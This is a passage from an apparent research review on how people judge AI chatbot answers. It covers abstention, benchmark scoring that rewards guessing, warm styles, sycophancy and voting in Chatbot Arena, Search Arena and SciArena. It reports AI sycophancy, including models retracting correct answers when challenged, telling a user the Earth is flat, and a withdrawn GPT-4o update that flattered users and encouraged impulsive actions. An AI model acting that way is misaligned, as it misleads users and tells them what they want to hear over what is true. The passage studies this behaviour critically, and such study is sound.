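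The two studies are compatible. A person could give a chatbot two out of five after learning that its answer was false, but only one if it had said "I don't know". Warren and colleagues didn't test a chatbot that said "I don't know", and Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues didn't test correct answers.

Confidence and source indicators had small effects, which disappeared once people knew the truth. Before that, people rated answers labelled high-confidence 0.15 points more accurate than those labelled low-confidence, about the same difference as between correct and incorrect answers. A label that is often wrong could therefore cancel out people's slight ability to recognise correct answers. High-confidence labels also led to a larger drop in trust once people learned the truth, averaging 0.57 points compared with 0.41 for low-confidence labels.

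People may also misunderstand the labels. In eight interviews before the experiment, some participants took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. Some took it as a sign that the system had already checked the answer, which gives them a reason to check less themselves.

The same project surveyed 1,000 American users, and 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about a health question, compared with 59% for everyday needs such as recipes and 42% for games. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. Like the specialists who wanted a system to admit its limits but seldom checked its citations, these users wanted more information about reliability than they sought. The reason may be the effort involved more than a lack of interest. One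 interviewee wanted sources but said she would probably not read them if she were in a rush.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Benchmarks discourage admitting ignorance at least as strongly as users do. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps explain why models keep hallucinating, or producing confident, plausible falsehoods. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining, however unsure the model is. For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points.

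Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Its rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations, the same order most participants chose in C.

Their remedy is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right, p, is above a threshold t, then a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is

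p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the 2025 preprint prints it as 2.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), the revised version of the paper, adds experimental evidence. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also had four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each question twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. This reduced both wrong and correct answers, so it would lower the models' scores on a leaderboard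 ranked by accuracy.

A model that is told the scoring rule can guess on an exam and hold back elsewhere. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy when the question included the rule for scoring errors, which suggests that GPT-5-mini had been withholding some answers it could have got right.

The argument leaves open whether users would accept a model that abstains more. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that benchmarks reward guessing but adds that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on their judgments learn to sound confident. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also treats benchmark scoring and human raters' approval as separate causes. If so, better benchmarks would remove only one of the incentives to guess, and a developer whose model abstained at the right moments might do well on them but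 still lose users.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, correctly says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. But abstaining also withholds some correct answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, when models hedged without being asked to, 64% of the hedged answers were wrong, compared with about 40% of the unhedged ones. At that rate, replacing 100 hedged answers with "I don't know" would remove 64 wrong answers and 36 right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 36/64, or about 0.56, times as much harm as a right answer does good.

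Doing the same to unhedged answers would require a harm of about 1.5. Hedges alone wouldn't solve the problem either, because 75% of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* were unhedged.

The right amount of abstention depends on how much harm users attach to a wrong answer, and the experiments give very different estimates. The participants in C chose a known falsehood over an abstention, which implies that the harm is below zero and that a model should always guess. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, among people who saw a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. If an abstention would have left trust unchanged, an error is about three times as bad as a correct answer is good, and a model should answer only when it is at least 76% sure. Part of the asymmetry may come from the scale, since the first ratings probably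 left more room to fall than to rise.

The estimate from C is the less credible guide to how assistants should behave. A falsehood does harm mostly when people believe it, and the participants in C knew that it was false, so they could enjoy the fuller reply without risk. A user who asks for a drug dose and gets a wrong figure without a warning is in a different position, and so is someone who has learned from experience that an assistant guesses. Kalai and colleagues similarly observe that inventing an expansion of an acronym is less serious than making a mistake about how much weight an elevator can carry.

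Finding out what users will tolerate would take a longer experiment. Participants could work through many questions with two assistants, one that always answers and one that abstains when its confidence is below a stated threshold, and be penalized for acting on wrong answers. They would then choose an assistant for the next session. Their choices would show whether they had come to value the abstentions, and varying the penalty would show how large it was when their preference changed.

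## Warm and agreeable answers

People may also like an answer for how it is written. Two answers can state the same facts, but one may be friendlier or side more readily with the user. In the model of a single choice, such qualities affect what people choose when they haven't noticed an error (b). They could also lower valuation (q) if people forgive errors in an answer they enjoyed reading.

People discussing warm chatbots often conflate two claims: that users prefer warmth, and that training a model to be warm makes it less accurate. Both could be true, but they need different evidence. A user can like a warm answer that is factually correct, and researchers can measure how this training affects accuracy without asking users.

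### The same facts in two styles

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied a chatbot's style while keeping the facts in its answers the same. They recruited 199 people online and randomly assigned each of them to either a warm or a neutral chatbot. Each participant was given six multiple-choice questions, all with that chatbot's answer already on the page. Both chatbots gave the right answer to three of the questions, chosen at random, and a wrong answer to the other three.

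The experiment measures reliance using a mixed design, in which style varies between participants and correctness varies within each participant. Everyone saw both right and wrong answers, so differences in knowledge or care between people can't explain the effect of correctness. The effect of warmth is harder to estimate because it depends on comparing two groups of about 100 people. Giving each person only one style made it less obvious that style was being studied, but it meant that nobody could say which style they preferred.

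Yazan and colleagues chose questions with a tempting wrong answer. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to show self-recognition in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a study in 2001, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, from a better-known study in 2006. The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones, so they contained the same errors. They opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and closed with a cheerful offer to say more.

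Participants could question the chatbot, click a button for a Google search, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. This setup is closer to ordinary searching than the experiments that gave people only one source.

Afterwards, participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78. Even the neutral chatbot came across as fairly warm, so the experiment tested the effect of extra warmth and had no cold chatbot for comparison.

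The next table converts the published estimates into multipliers of the odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For trust and familiarity, the multiplier compares people one standard deviation apart.

| Factor | Chatbot right: odds of a correct answer | Chatbot wrong: odds of a correct answer | Chatbot wrong: odds of choosing its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
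| Warm style | 1.9 (p = 0.057) | 0.75 (p = 0.347) | 2.1 (p = 0.030) |
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 (p = 0.005) | 0.69 (p = 0.028) | 2.0 (p < 0.001) |
| Familiarity with the topic | 1.4 (p = 0.037) | 0.64 (p = 0.005) | 1.5 (p = 0.008) |

Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong, but it made people more likely to choose the chatbot's answer when that answer was wrong. It multiplied the odds of doing so by 2.1, which would raise a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot to about 58%. The 95% interval is wide, from 42% to 72%.

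People followed more wrong answers but did not become significantly less accurate. This can happen because each question had four options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The accuracy estimate is also imprecise. Its interval runs from a multiplier of about 0.4 to about 1.3, so it is consistent with either a serious loss of accuracy or a small gain.

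Yazan and colleagues emphasize that warmth increased agreement when the chatbot was wrong, but their estimate for right answers is nearly as large and only just misses significance. On the logarithmic scale of the analysis, the estimates are 0.72 for wrong answers and 0.66 for right ones, each with a standard error of more than 0.3, so they are not evidence that warmth works differently on wrong answers. Warmth more likely makes people somewhat more willing to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Their hypothesis was about agreement in general, and the effect across all answers was not significant (p = 0.077). This is suggestive evidence that warmth increases reliance, and another experiment of the same size could easily miss the effect.

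Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking was mostly habitual, with 82 participants visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. When asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven people mentioned its warmth, and four of those saw it as a reason to trust the chatbot less. Yazan and colleagues infer that warmth influenced people without their noticing. That is possible, but people may also have rarely mentioned warmth because it made little difference to them.

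### Trust and familiarity

Trust and familiarity helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Across all answers, neither was significantly related to people's accuracy, because the chatbot was right half the time and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, people who trust it would probably be more accurate than people who don't.

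However, participants rated their trust in chatbots after the task. Low trust may have led them to catch errors, but catching errors may also have lowered their trust. Someone who checked the answers and found three wrong had a new reason to call chatbots unreliable.

The familiarity result is more surprising, since people who know a topic should catch more errors. Average familiarity ranged only from 1.7 to 2.3 on a seven-point scale, however, so the comparison is mostly between people who knew nothing about a topic and people who knew a little. On questions like these, people who knew a little could do worse than people who knew nothing. For example, someone who had read about animals and mirrors had probably read about the elephants. The programmers and mathematicians in earlier studies had far more knowledge to draw on, so this result doesn't show that expertise makes errors harder to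 see.

Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict accuracy, but consulting other AI tools did. People who generally consulted more AI tools were more accurate than other people, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted more of them than usual. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of person who uses several AI tools, so this breakdown by Yazan and colleagues gives little support to their suggestion of consulting other AI tools to check answers.

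### A conversational chatbot that spreads misinformation

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested a similar quality with health advice. They randomly assigned 477 people to a chatbot with many or few conversational cues and to one of four arrangements for checking its answer. McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a news article from Penn State University, reports that participants thought they were testing a new health assistant. Each sent it one prompt from a prepared set, received false information and rated its credibility. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

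People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this with the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. They argue that a conversational manner keeps this assumption from coming to mind, so people trust the machine more.

All the answers were false, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational manner raises the credibility of false answers more than that of true ones. It may raise both equally, as the similar estimates for right and wrong answers in *The Decision to Verify* suggest. A significant effect could also be small, since with roughly 240 people at each level of conversationality, a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations would be statistically significant.

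The four arrangements were an answer with no check, an icon warning that the information might be incorrect, an optional verification button, and a verification button that people had to click before continuing. The icon alone did not reduce trust. People who clicked a button became more sceptical, and nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it. Some of them may have done so because they already had doubts, so the required button is a fairer test of the button's effect. Like the marks on false sentences, a verification button requires a reliable way to check the answer, and a developer who had one could correct the answer before showing it.

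### What people say they would give up

Unlike either experiment, an earlier survey asked people whether they would accept less accuracy for a manner they preferred. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) analyzed replies from 173 American adults who had used both ChatGPT and Google. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements that they would prefer ChatGPT for finding information because of some quality, "even if it sometimes provides incorrect or misleading information".

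| Reason for preferring ChatGPT despite errors | Daily users of both (113 people) | Daily users of Google only (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to use | 3.54 | 2.38 |
| More human-like and personal | 3.52 | 2.72 |
| Conversational | 3.48 | 2.68 |

Daily users of both leaned towards agreeing, while the Google users leaned towards disagreeing. Yazan and colleagues suggest that most people might accept some loss of factuality for a smoother interaction. Weighted by group size, though, the average for the human-like manner is 3.24, only slightly above the neutral point of 3, and the other two averages are lower.

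The answers are also weaker evidence of what respondents value than they seem. The statement gives no error rate for ChatGPT or Google, and Google also sometimes leads people to false information. Someone who believes ChatGPT is more accurate can agree with the statement without being willing to give up accuracy. Many respondents probably believed this, since daily users of both rated ChatGPT slightly more trustworthy than Google (4.30 against 4.17), and 58% of them chose ChatGPT when asked which they trusted more. Those who disagreed may have disliked ChatGPT for other reasons.

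Daily users of both ChatGPT and Google also gave almost the same rating to all three statements, which suggests that they were expressing a general liking for ChatGPT instead of weighing each quality against accuracy. Yazan and colleagues point out that these users may have expected to catch mistakes on Google, since they used it every day. Planning to check an answer would make a less accurate first answer more acceptable.

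The differences by age are less clear than the abstract implies. The abstract describes middle-aged adults as trusting ChatGPT more, and people aged 30 to 40 did give it the highest average trust rating, 4.26. But those aged 40 to 55 gave it the lowest, 3.79, and those over 55 gave it 4.15. The over-55s were also the least willing to accept errors for any of the three reasons.

A more informative question would include error rates, for example by asking people to choose between a friendly assistant that is wrong on one question in ten and a plain one that is wrong on one in twenty. It would be better still to have people use both before choosing, as in the test of abstaining assistants proposed above.

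### Agreement with the user

An answer can please users through its warm tone or by agreeing with what they already think. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a mistaken belief. Sycophancy conflicts with correctness more directly than warmth does, because an answer that agrees with a mistaken user is also wrong.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, documented sycophancy in five assistants. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, but when the user replied that this didn't seem right, it apologized and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions when challenged in this way. Even a wrong answer that the user suggested while saying they weren't sure could reduce accuracy, by as much as 27%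 for Llama 2.

Sharma and colleagues then asked whether human preferences had encouraged this. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful reply in each pair. They used GPT-4 to label how the two replies differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how well each feature predicted people's choices.

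Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply was chosen, but no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. With other features equal, agreement therefore turns an even choice into about 56 to 44 at most. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. Some of the preference for agreement may be reasonable, because users are often right and replies that match their beliefs are therefore often correct.

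Sharma and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which people and preference models chose between a correction and a well-written reply that confirmed the user's misconception. Developers train preference models on human choices to predict which reply people would like better. Both groups tended to choose the truthful reply but sometimes chose the sycophantic one. Neither was told which reply was false, and a convincing defence of a common misconception is hard to recognize as wrong, especially for someone who shares it. The models tested are now dated, but readers still face the same difficulty.

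Later researchers have tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human choices using a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

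The same paper summarizes two 2026 studies by Cheng and colleagues. One examined social sycophancy, which concerns how a model treats the user as a person, and found slightly more of it in preferred than in rejected replies across four datasets. The other found that users could prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their dealings with other people.

Personal advice usually can't be marked correct or incorrect, even by an expert, though it can still be bad advice. An example is a reply to someone who asks whether they were right to skip a friend's wedding. If users prefer the reply that takes their side, this may show that people like being told they were right, but it doesn't show that they prefer incorrect answers to correct ones, as it could with a quiz or a proof. To learn whether people would accept a false statement in order to be told they were right, researchers need questions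 with known answers, such as those used by Sharma and colleagues.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too agreeable. The company described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and gave a fuller account a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

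The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A reward signal is a score that the model is trained to increase. OpenAI considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can favor agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

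Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automatic evaluations, which generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users. Such tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results seemed to show that people liked the new model.

Some expert testers, employees who spend time talking with each new model, said that the updated model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about changes in its tone and style. Nobody in this round explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked it. The update had good test results, and OpenAI released it despite the impressions of a few testers. The company later called this the wrong decision.

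The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawn version had flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

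The case is good evidence that short-term approval can mislead a developer. The A/B test was also a poor check on this change, because OpenAI had added thumbs ratings to the training and the test also measured them. A model trained to earn approval will tend to earn it in the test, even if its replies have not improved in other ways.

The episode is weaker evidence about correctness. OpenAI published neither the size of the preference nor any error rates, and the worst behavior it describes concerns emotional support and personal decisions, where few replies can be marked right or wrong. The episode also doesn't show a stable preference for flattery, since user feedback contributed to the withdrawal. In its first post, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. People may enjoy flattery at first but tire of it over time,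 which a comparison of single replies can't detect.

### Training for warmth and its cost in accuracy

None of this shows that warmth makes a model less accurate. The warm chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* was exactly as accurate as the neutral one because Yazan and colleagues had fixed the facts in advance. But in practice, developers train a model to adopt a certain manner and then let it write its own answers.

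Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how training for warmth affects five models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbot's replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained each model further on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

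The warm versions made more errors on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate an average increase of 7.43 points after allowing for differences between models and tests. They cite increases of 10 to 30 points in their abstract, but the average is a better guide to the overall effect. That average increase is large enough to matter, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

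The gap widened when the question included a personal remark or a mistaken belief. It reached 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who felt down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model explained that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model offered sympathy and told the user they were right. Warmth and sycophancy are separate in principle, but training for warmth also increased sycophancy.

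Several comparison conditions help to rule out other explanations:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so the training had not damaged their abilities in general.
- Warm replies were shorter, by 143 characters on average. Shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
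- Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The effect on errors ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, so further training did not by itself cause the loss.

The cold condition is the most useful of these, but warm and cold rewrites may differ in more than warmth. A cold style is direct by definition, and directness may help a model contradict a user. The rewriting may also have softened some corrections in the training conversations, though it was meant to preserve their content. Either effect would still be a drawback of warmth as developers are likely to produce it, but more careful training examples might avoid it.

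Developers can also ask for warmth in the model's standing instructions, without further training. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports that this had similar but smaller and less consistent effects on the two models tested. Errors still rose by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

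No users took part in these accuracy tests, so they can't show whether people prefer warm models. The evidence that people do is mostly indirect and consists of higher credibility ratings, stated willingness to accept errors, and a company's report that users liked an agreeable model. Yazan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a warm style did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot. A direct test would ask people to choose between warm and neutral versions of the same correct answer, then repeat the choice with an error in the warm version. Telling some of them about the error would show how much accuracy they would give up for warmth.

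Even without that test, a rough calculation shows how the effects on users and on models could combine. It assumes that a neutral chatbot is wrong on 20% of questions and that a user accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The next table applies the estimated effects of warmth on agreement from *The Decision to Verify*, then adds 7.43 percentage points to the chatbot's error rate.

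| Chatbot | Right answers accepted (% of all questions) | Wrong answers accepted (% of all questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 64 | 8 |
| Warm style, same facts | 71 | 12 |
| Warm through training, more errors | 64 | 16 |

The estimates are uncertain, especially for agreement, and they come from different models and questions. If they are roughly right, warmth alone makes people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The errors that training adds then cancel the gain in accepted right answers, and the user accepts twice as many wrong answers as with the neutral chatbot. Yet the user would also accept 80% of this chatbot's answers, compared with 72% of the neutral one's, and might well rate it as more helpful.

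## Votes in public arenas: length, formatting and citations

Visitors to an arena ask their own questions, whereas researchers supplied the questions in most of the experiments so far. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the voting on Chatbot Arena, a widely cited site that anyone can use for free. A visitor types a prompt and sees side-by-side answers from two anonymous models chosen by the site. They can continue the conversation for as long as they like before pressing one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, tie, or both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote. The votes feed a public ranking, and developers can also use votes of this kind to train models.

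The site has no answer key, so voters are not told which answer is correct. A model that makes fewer errors can therefore gain votes for its accuracy only when voters notice the difference and care about it.

### From votes to a ranking

Models in an arena face different opponents, so a plain win rate would favor a model that happened to meet weak ones. Most arenas instead use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and assumes that the log-odds of a win equal the difference in strengths:

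log[P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = β(A) − β(B)

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their votes. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. If B also beats C 60% of the time, the two differences add up, and A should beat C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. The formula gives this prediction even if A and C have never been compared.

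Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A model that wins 60% of the time is about 70 points ahead.

Assigning each model a single strength is a simplification. If programmers prefer model A and people asking for recipes prefer model C, the ranking depends on how many of each visit the site. Some arenas drop ties, while others count a tie as half a win for each model.

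### How much a difference in accuracy moves the vote

Suppose that model A answers 96% of questions correctly and model B 90%, and that their errors are independent. Exactly one model is right on 0.96 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.90 = 13.2% of questions. Suppose also that voters pick the correct answer on 60% of those questions and split evenly on all other questions.

| Which model is right | Share of questions (%) | Votes for A if 60% pick the correct answer (%) | Votes for A if everyone picks it (%) |
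|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 86.4 | 50 | 50 |
| Only A | 9.6 | 60 | 100 |
| Only B | 3.6 | 40 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 50 | 50 |
| All questions | 100 | 50.6 | 53.0 |

Model B makes two and a half times as many errors as A, but A wins only 50.6% of the votes. Even if every voter recognized every error and voted accordingly, A would win only 53.0%. On the Elo scale, these leads are about 4 and 21 points. A site would need about 54,000 independent votes between the two models to have an 80% chance of detecting the first lead, and about 2,200 for the second.

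The result depends less on independence than it seems to. If s is the share of voters who pick the correct answer when only one is correct, and a and b are the two models' accuracies, then

A's share of votes = 1/2 + (s − 1/2)(a − b)

The result depends only on the difference in accuracy, so it would be the same if A were right on every question that B got right. The formula also shows why votes become less informative about correctness as models improve. If two models are right 99% and 98% of the time, the better one would win 50.1% of votes at s = 0.6 and 50.5% with perfect recognition.

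A tie button can help. If voters declared a tie whenever both answers were right or both were wrong, and the site dropped the ties, A would win 54.5% of the remaining votes at s = 0.6 and 72.7% with perfect recognition. But voters who see two correct answers often still vote for one because it is clearer or because of its length. In the Chatbot Arena data that Chen and colleagues studied, only 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad".

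### Adding features of the answers

To see whether length or formatting goes with winning, analysts add the differences between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

log[P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or number of citations, measured in standard deviations. Each γ estimates how strongly that feature is associated with winning, after controlling for the other features and for which systems wrote the answers. Ranking the systems by their strengths β gives a style-adjusted ranking.

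*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a length coefficient of 0.334. Between two otherwise equal answers, the one that is longer by one standard deviation would win 58% of votes. That 8-point gain is far larger than the 0.6 points that model A gained from its accuracy in the example. If length itself caused this gain, model B could cancel A's lead with an answer about 0.07 standard deviations longer.

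But the coefficient may reflect differences in correctness rather than an effect of length itself. Suppose voters notice every error and care about nothing else, and a model writes longer answers when it knows more, so its long answers are right 95% of the time and its short ones 85%. By the formula above, the longer answer would win 55% of votes, which gives a coefficient of about 0.20 for being the longer answer. Voters who missed every error but liked long answers could produce the same coefficient.

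Adjusting votes for length would remove a bias if voters favor length itself, but it would remove real evidence of accuracy if longer answers win because they are more accurate. Votes alone can't show which case applies. An experiment could test this by randomly adding or removing formatting or padding while keeping the content of the answer the same.

### Citations in Search Arena

Search Arena is a section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web before they answer. Between March 18 and May 8, 2025, Miroyan and colleagues collected 24,069 conversations there and 12,652 votes on 13 models. They examined which features of the answers were associated with winning votes.

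Answers with more citations won more often (γ = 0.209). Answers that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media won slightly more often, while those that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often. On questions about recent events, voters who distrust Wikipedia may well be choosing the more accurate answer. In one case, the rejected answer to a question about sports news relied on Wikipedia, while the preferred one cited a news outlet with more recent information.

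For a smaller sample of about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also checked whether the citations supported the text. A language model split each answer into claims, compared each claim with the web page cited for it, and labelled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and the number of irrelevant ones 0.27. Either effect would raise an answer's share of votes from 50% to about 57%. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

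Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. The two estimated coefficients are almost equal, but the sample is too small to establish that the true coefficients are too. With 800 votes, the standard error of each coefficient is at least 2/√800, or about 0.07, and the standard error of their difference is about 0.1. The true coefficient for supporting citations could therefore be 0.2 higher or lower than the one for irrelevant citations. Length may also account for part of both coefficients, since longer answers contain more claims and tend to have more citations of every kind.

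The sample gives fairly good evidence that irrelevant citations did not reduce an answer's votes. A likely reason is that voters rarely opened the links. Among the irrelevant citations, Miroyan and colleagues found sources that were only loosely related to the claim and claims that departed subtly from what the source said. Nobody can notice these problems without reading the page. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make a claim false, since a date can be correct even if its link goes to the wrong page. These coefficients therefore concern how well answers were supported more than whether they were right.

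In Łajewska and colleagues' experiment, adding a source link to an answer had no detectable effect on crowd workers' ratings. The researchers controlled which answers had links, whereas in Search Arena the models determined how many citations each answer had. An answer with many citations may have won because it contained more information.

Length mattered less for prompts that asked for a factual lookup, where its coefficient was 0.156, less than half the overall figure. This is consistent with voters wanting short replies to short questions, but it doesn't show that they chose the correct reply.

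To check that people were not voting at random, Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. As a rough guide, if one answer in each pair is better, and experts and users each identify it independently with the same probability x, they would agree with probability x² + (1 − x)², which equals 0.68 when x is 0.8.

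That calculation is too harsh because it counts every disagreement as someone's mistake. Miroyan and colleagues do not equate the preferred answer with the correct one, and they point out that only the user knows what the question was for. An expert may prefer a thorough comparison of two laptops when the user only wanted to know which one is lighter.

### Researchers as voters

In a similar arena for questions about scientific literature, voters did seem to care whether citations supported the text. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour of training. The site later opened to the public, and its ranking is based on 20,832 votes. A typical question is about the current challenges in characterizing large RNA molecules for therapies.

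The site retrieves up to 30 passages from scientific papers for each question and gives the same passages to both models. It has the models write plain text without bold type or bullet points, and another language model then makes the formatting consistent. Differences between the answers therefore come mostly from how each model used the passages.

Zhao and colleagues fitted the same kind of extended Bradley-Terry model.

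| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) |

In SciArena, an answer with one standard deviation more supporting citations than its rival would win about 54% of votes instead of 50%, while one with the same excess of unsupported citations would win about 46%. The researchers' votes were fairly consistent. A second expert from a similar field made the same choice 82% of the time, and voters who judged the same pair again after at least two weeks repeated their choice 94% of the time.

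Sampling error is unlikely to explain why unsupported citations were associated with wins in one arena and losses in the other. The two coefficients differ by about 0.42, which would still be about three standard errors if the standard error in Search Arena were twice the minimum.

Expertise is an obvious explanation. Researchers may recognize errors that a general user would have to look up, because they know the cited paper or can tell from its title that it can't support the claim. They may also care more about citations because they have to defend them in their own work.

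Several other differences could also contribute. Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, so a strong dislike of contradicting citations could hide indifference to irrelevant ones. The two teams also used different procedures to label citations, and more citations would count as irrelevant under a stricter procedure. Search Arena's models ran their own web searches, so an answer with many loosely related links may have come from a model that searched more widely and found better material overall. Applying the same labels to both sets of votes would remove the first two differences. Isolating the effect of expertise would require researchers and general users to judge the same pairs of answers.

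Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons with more controls. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, meaning how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. They measure diversity by entropy,

diversity = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of citations that goes to each source. Eight citations to eight different papers have a diversity of 3, while eight citations divided equally between two papers have a diversity of 1.

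With the other features held fixed, a one-standard-deviation increase in citation diversity was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, though this effect was barely significant (p = 0.043). A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations was associated with a 3.6-point lower chance.

This is compatible with the small positive coefficient for citation count that Zhao and colleagues found on the same site, because their analysis did not hold diversity fixed. An answer with more citations usually cites more distinct papers, so their coefficient included the benefit of citing more papers. When diversity is fixed, extra citations mostly repeat papers that the answer has already cited. Voters may find this repetition tiresome, or may take it as a sign that the model relied on a few sources.

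The length coefficient changed in the same way. Zhao and colleagues found that longer answers won more often, but length had no significant effect (−1.2 points) in the reanalysis, which also measured how much of an answer's content was missing from its rival. An answer's chance of winning rose by 4.2 points for each standard deviation of this unique content. This suggests that the researchers who voted were mostly rewarding the content that longer answers added.

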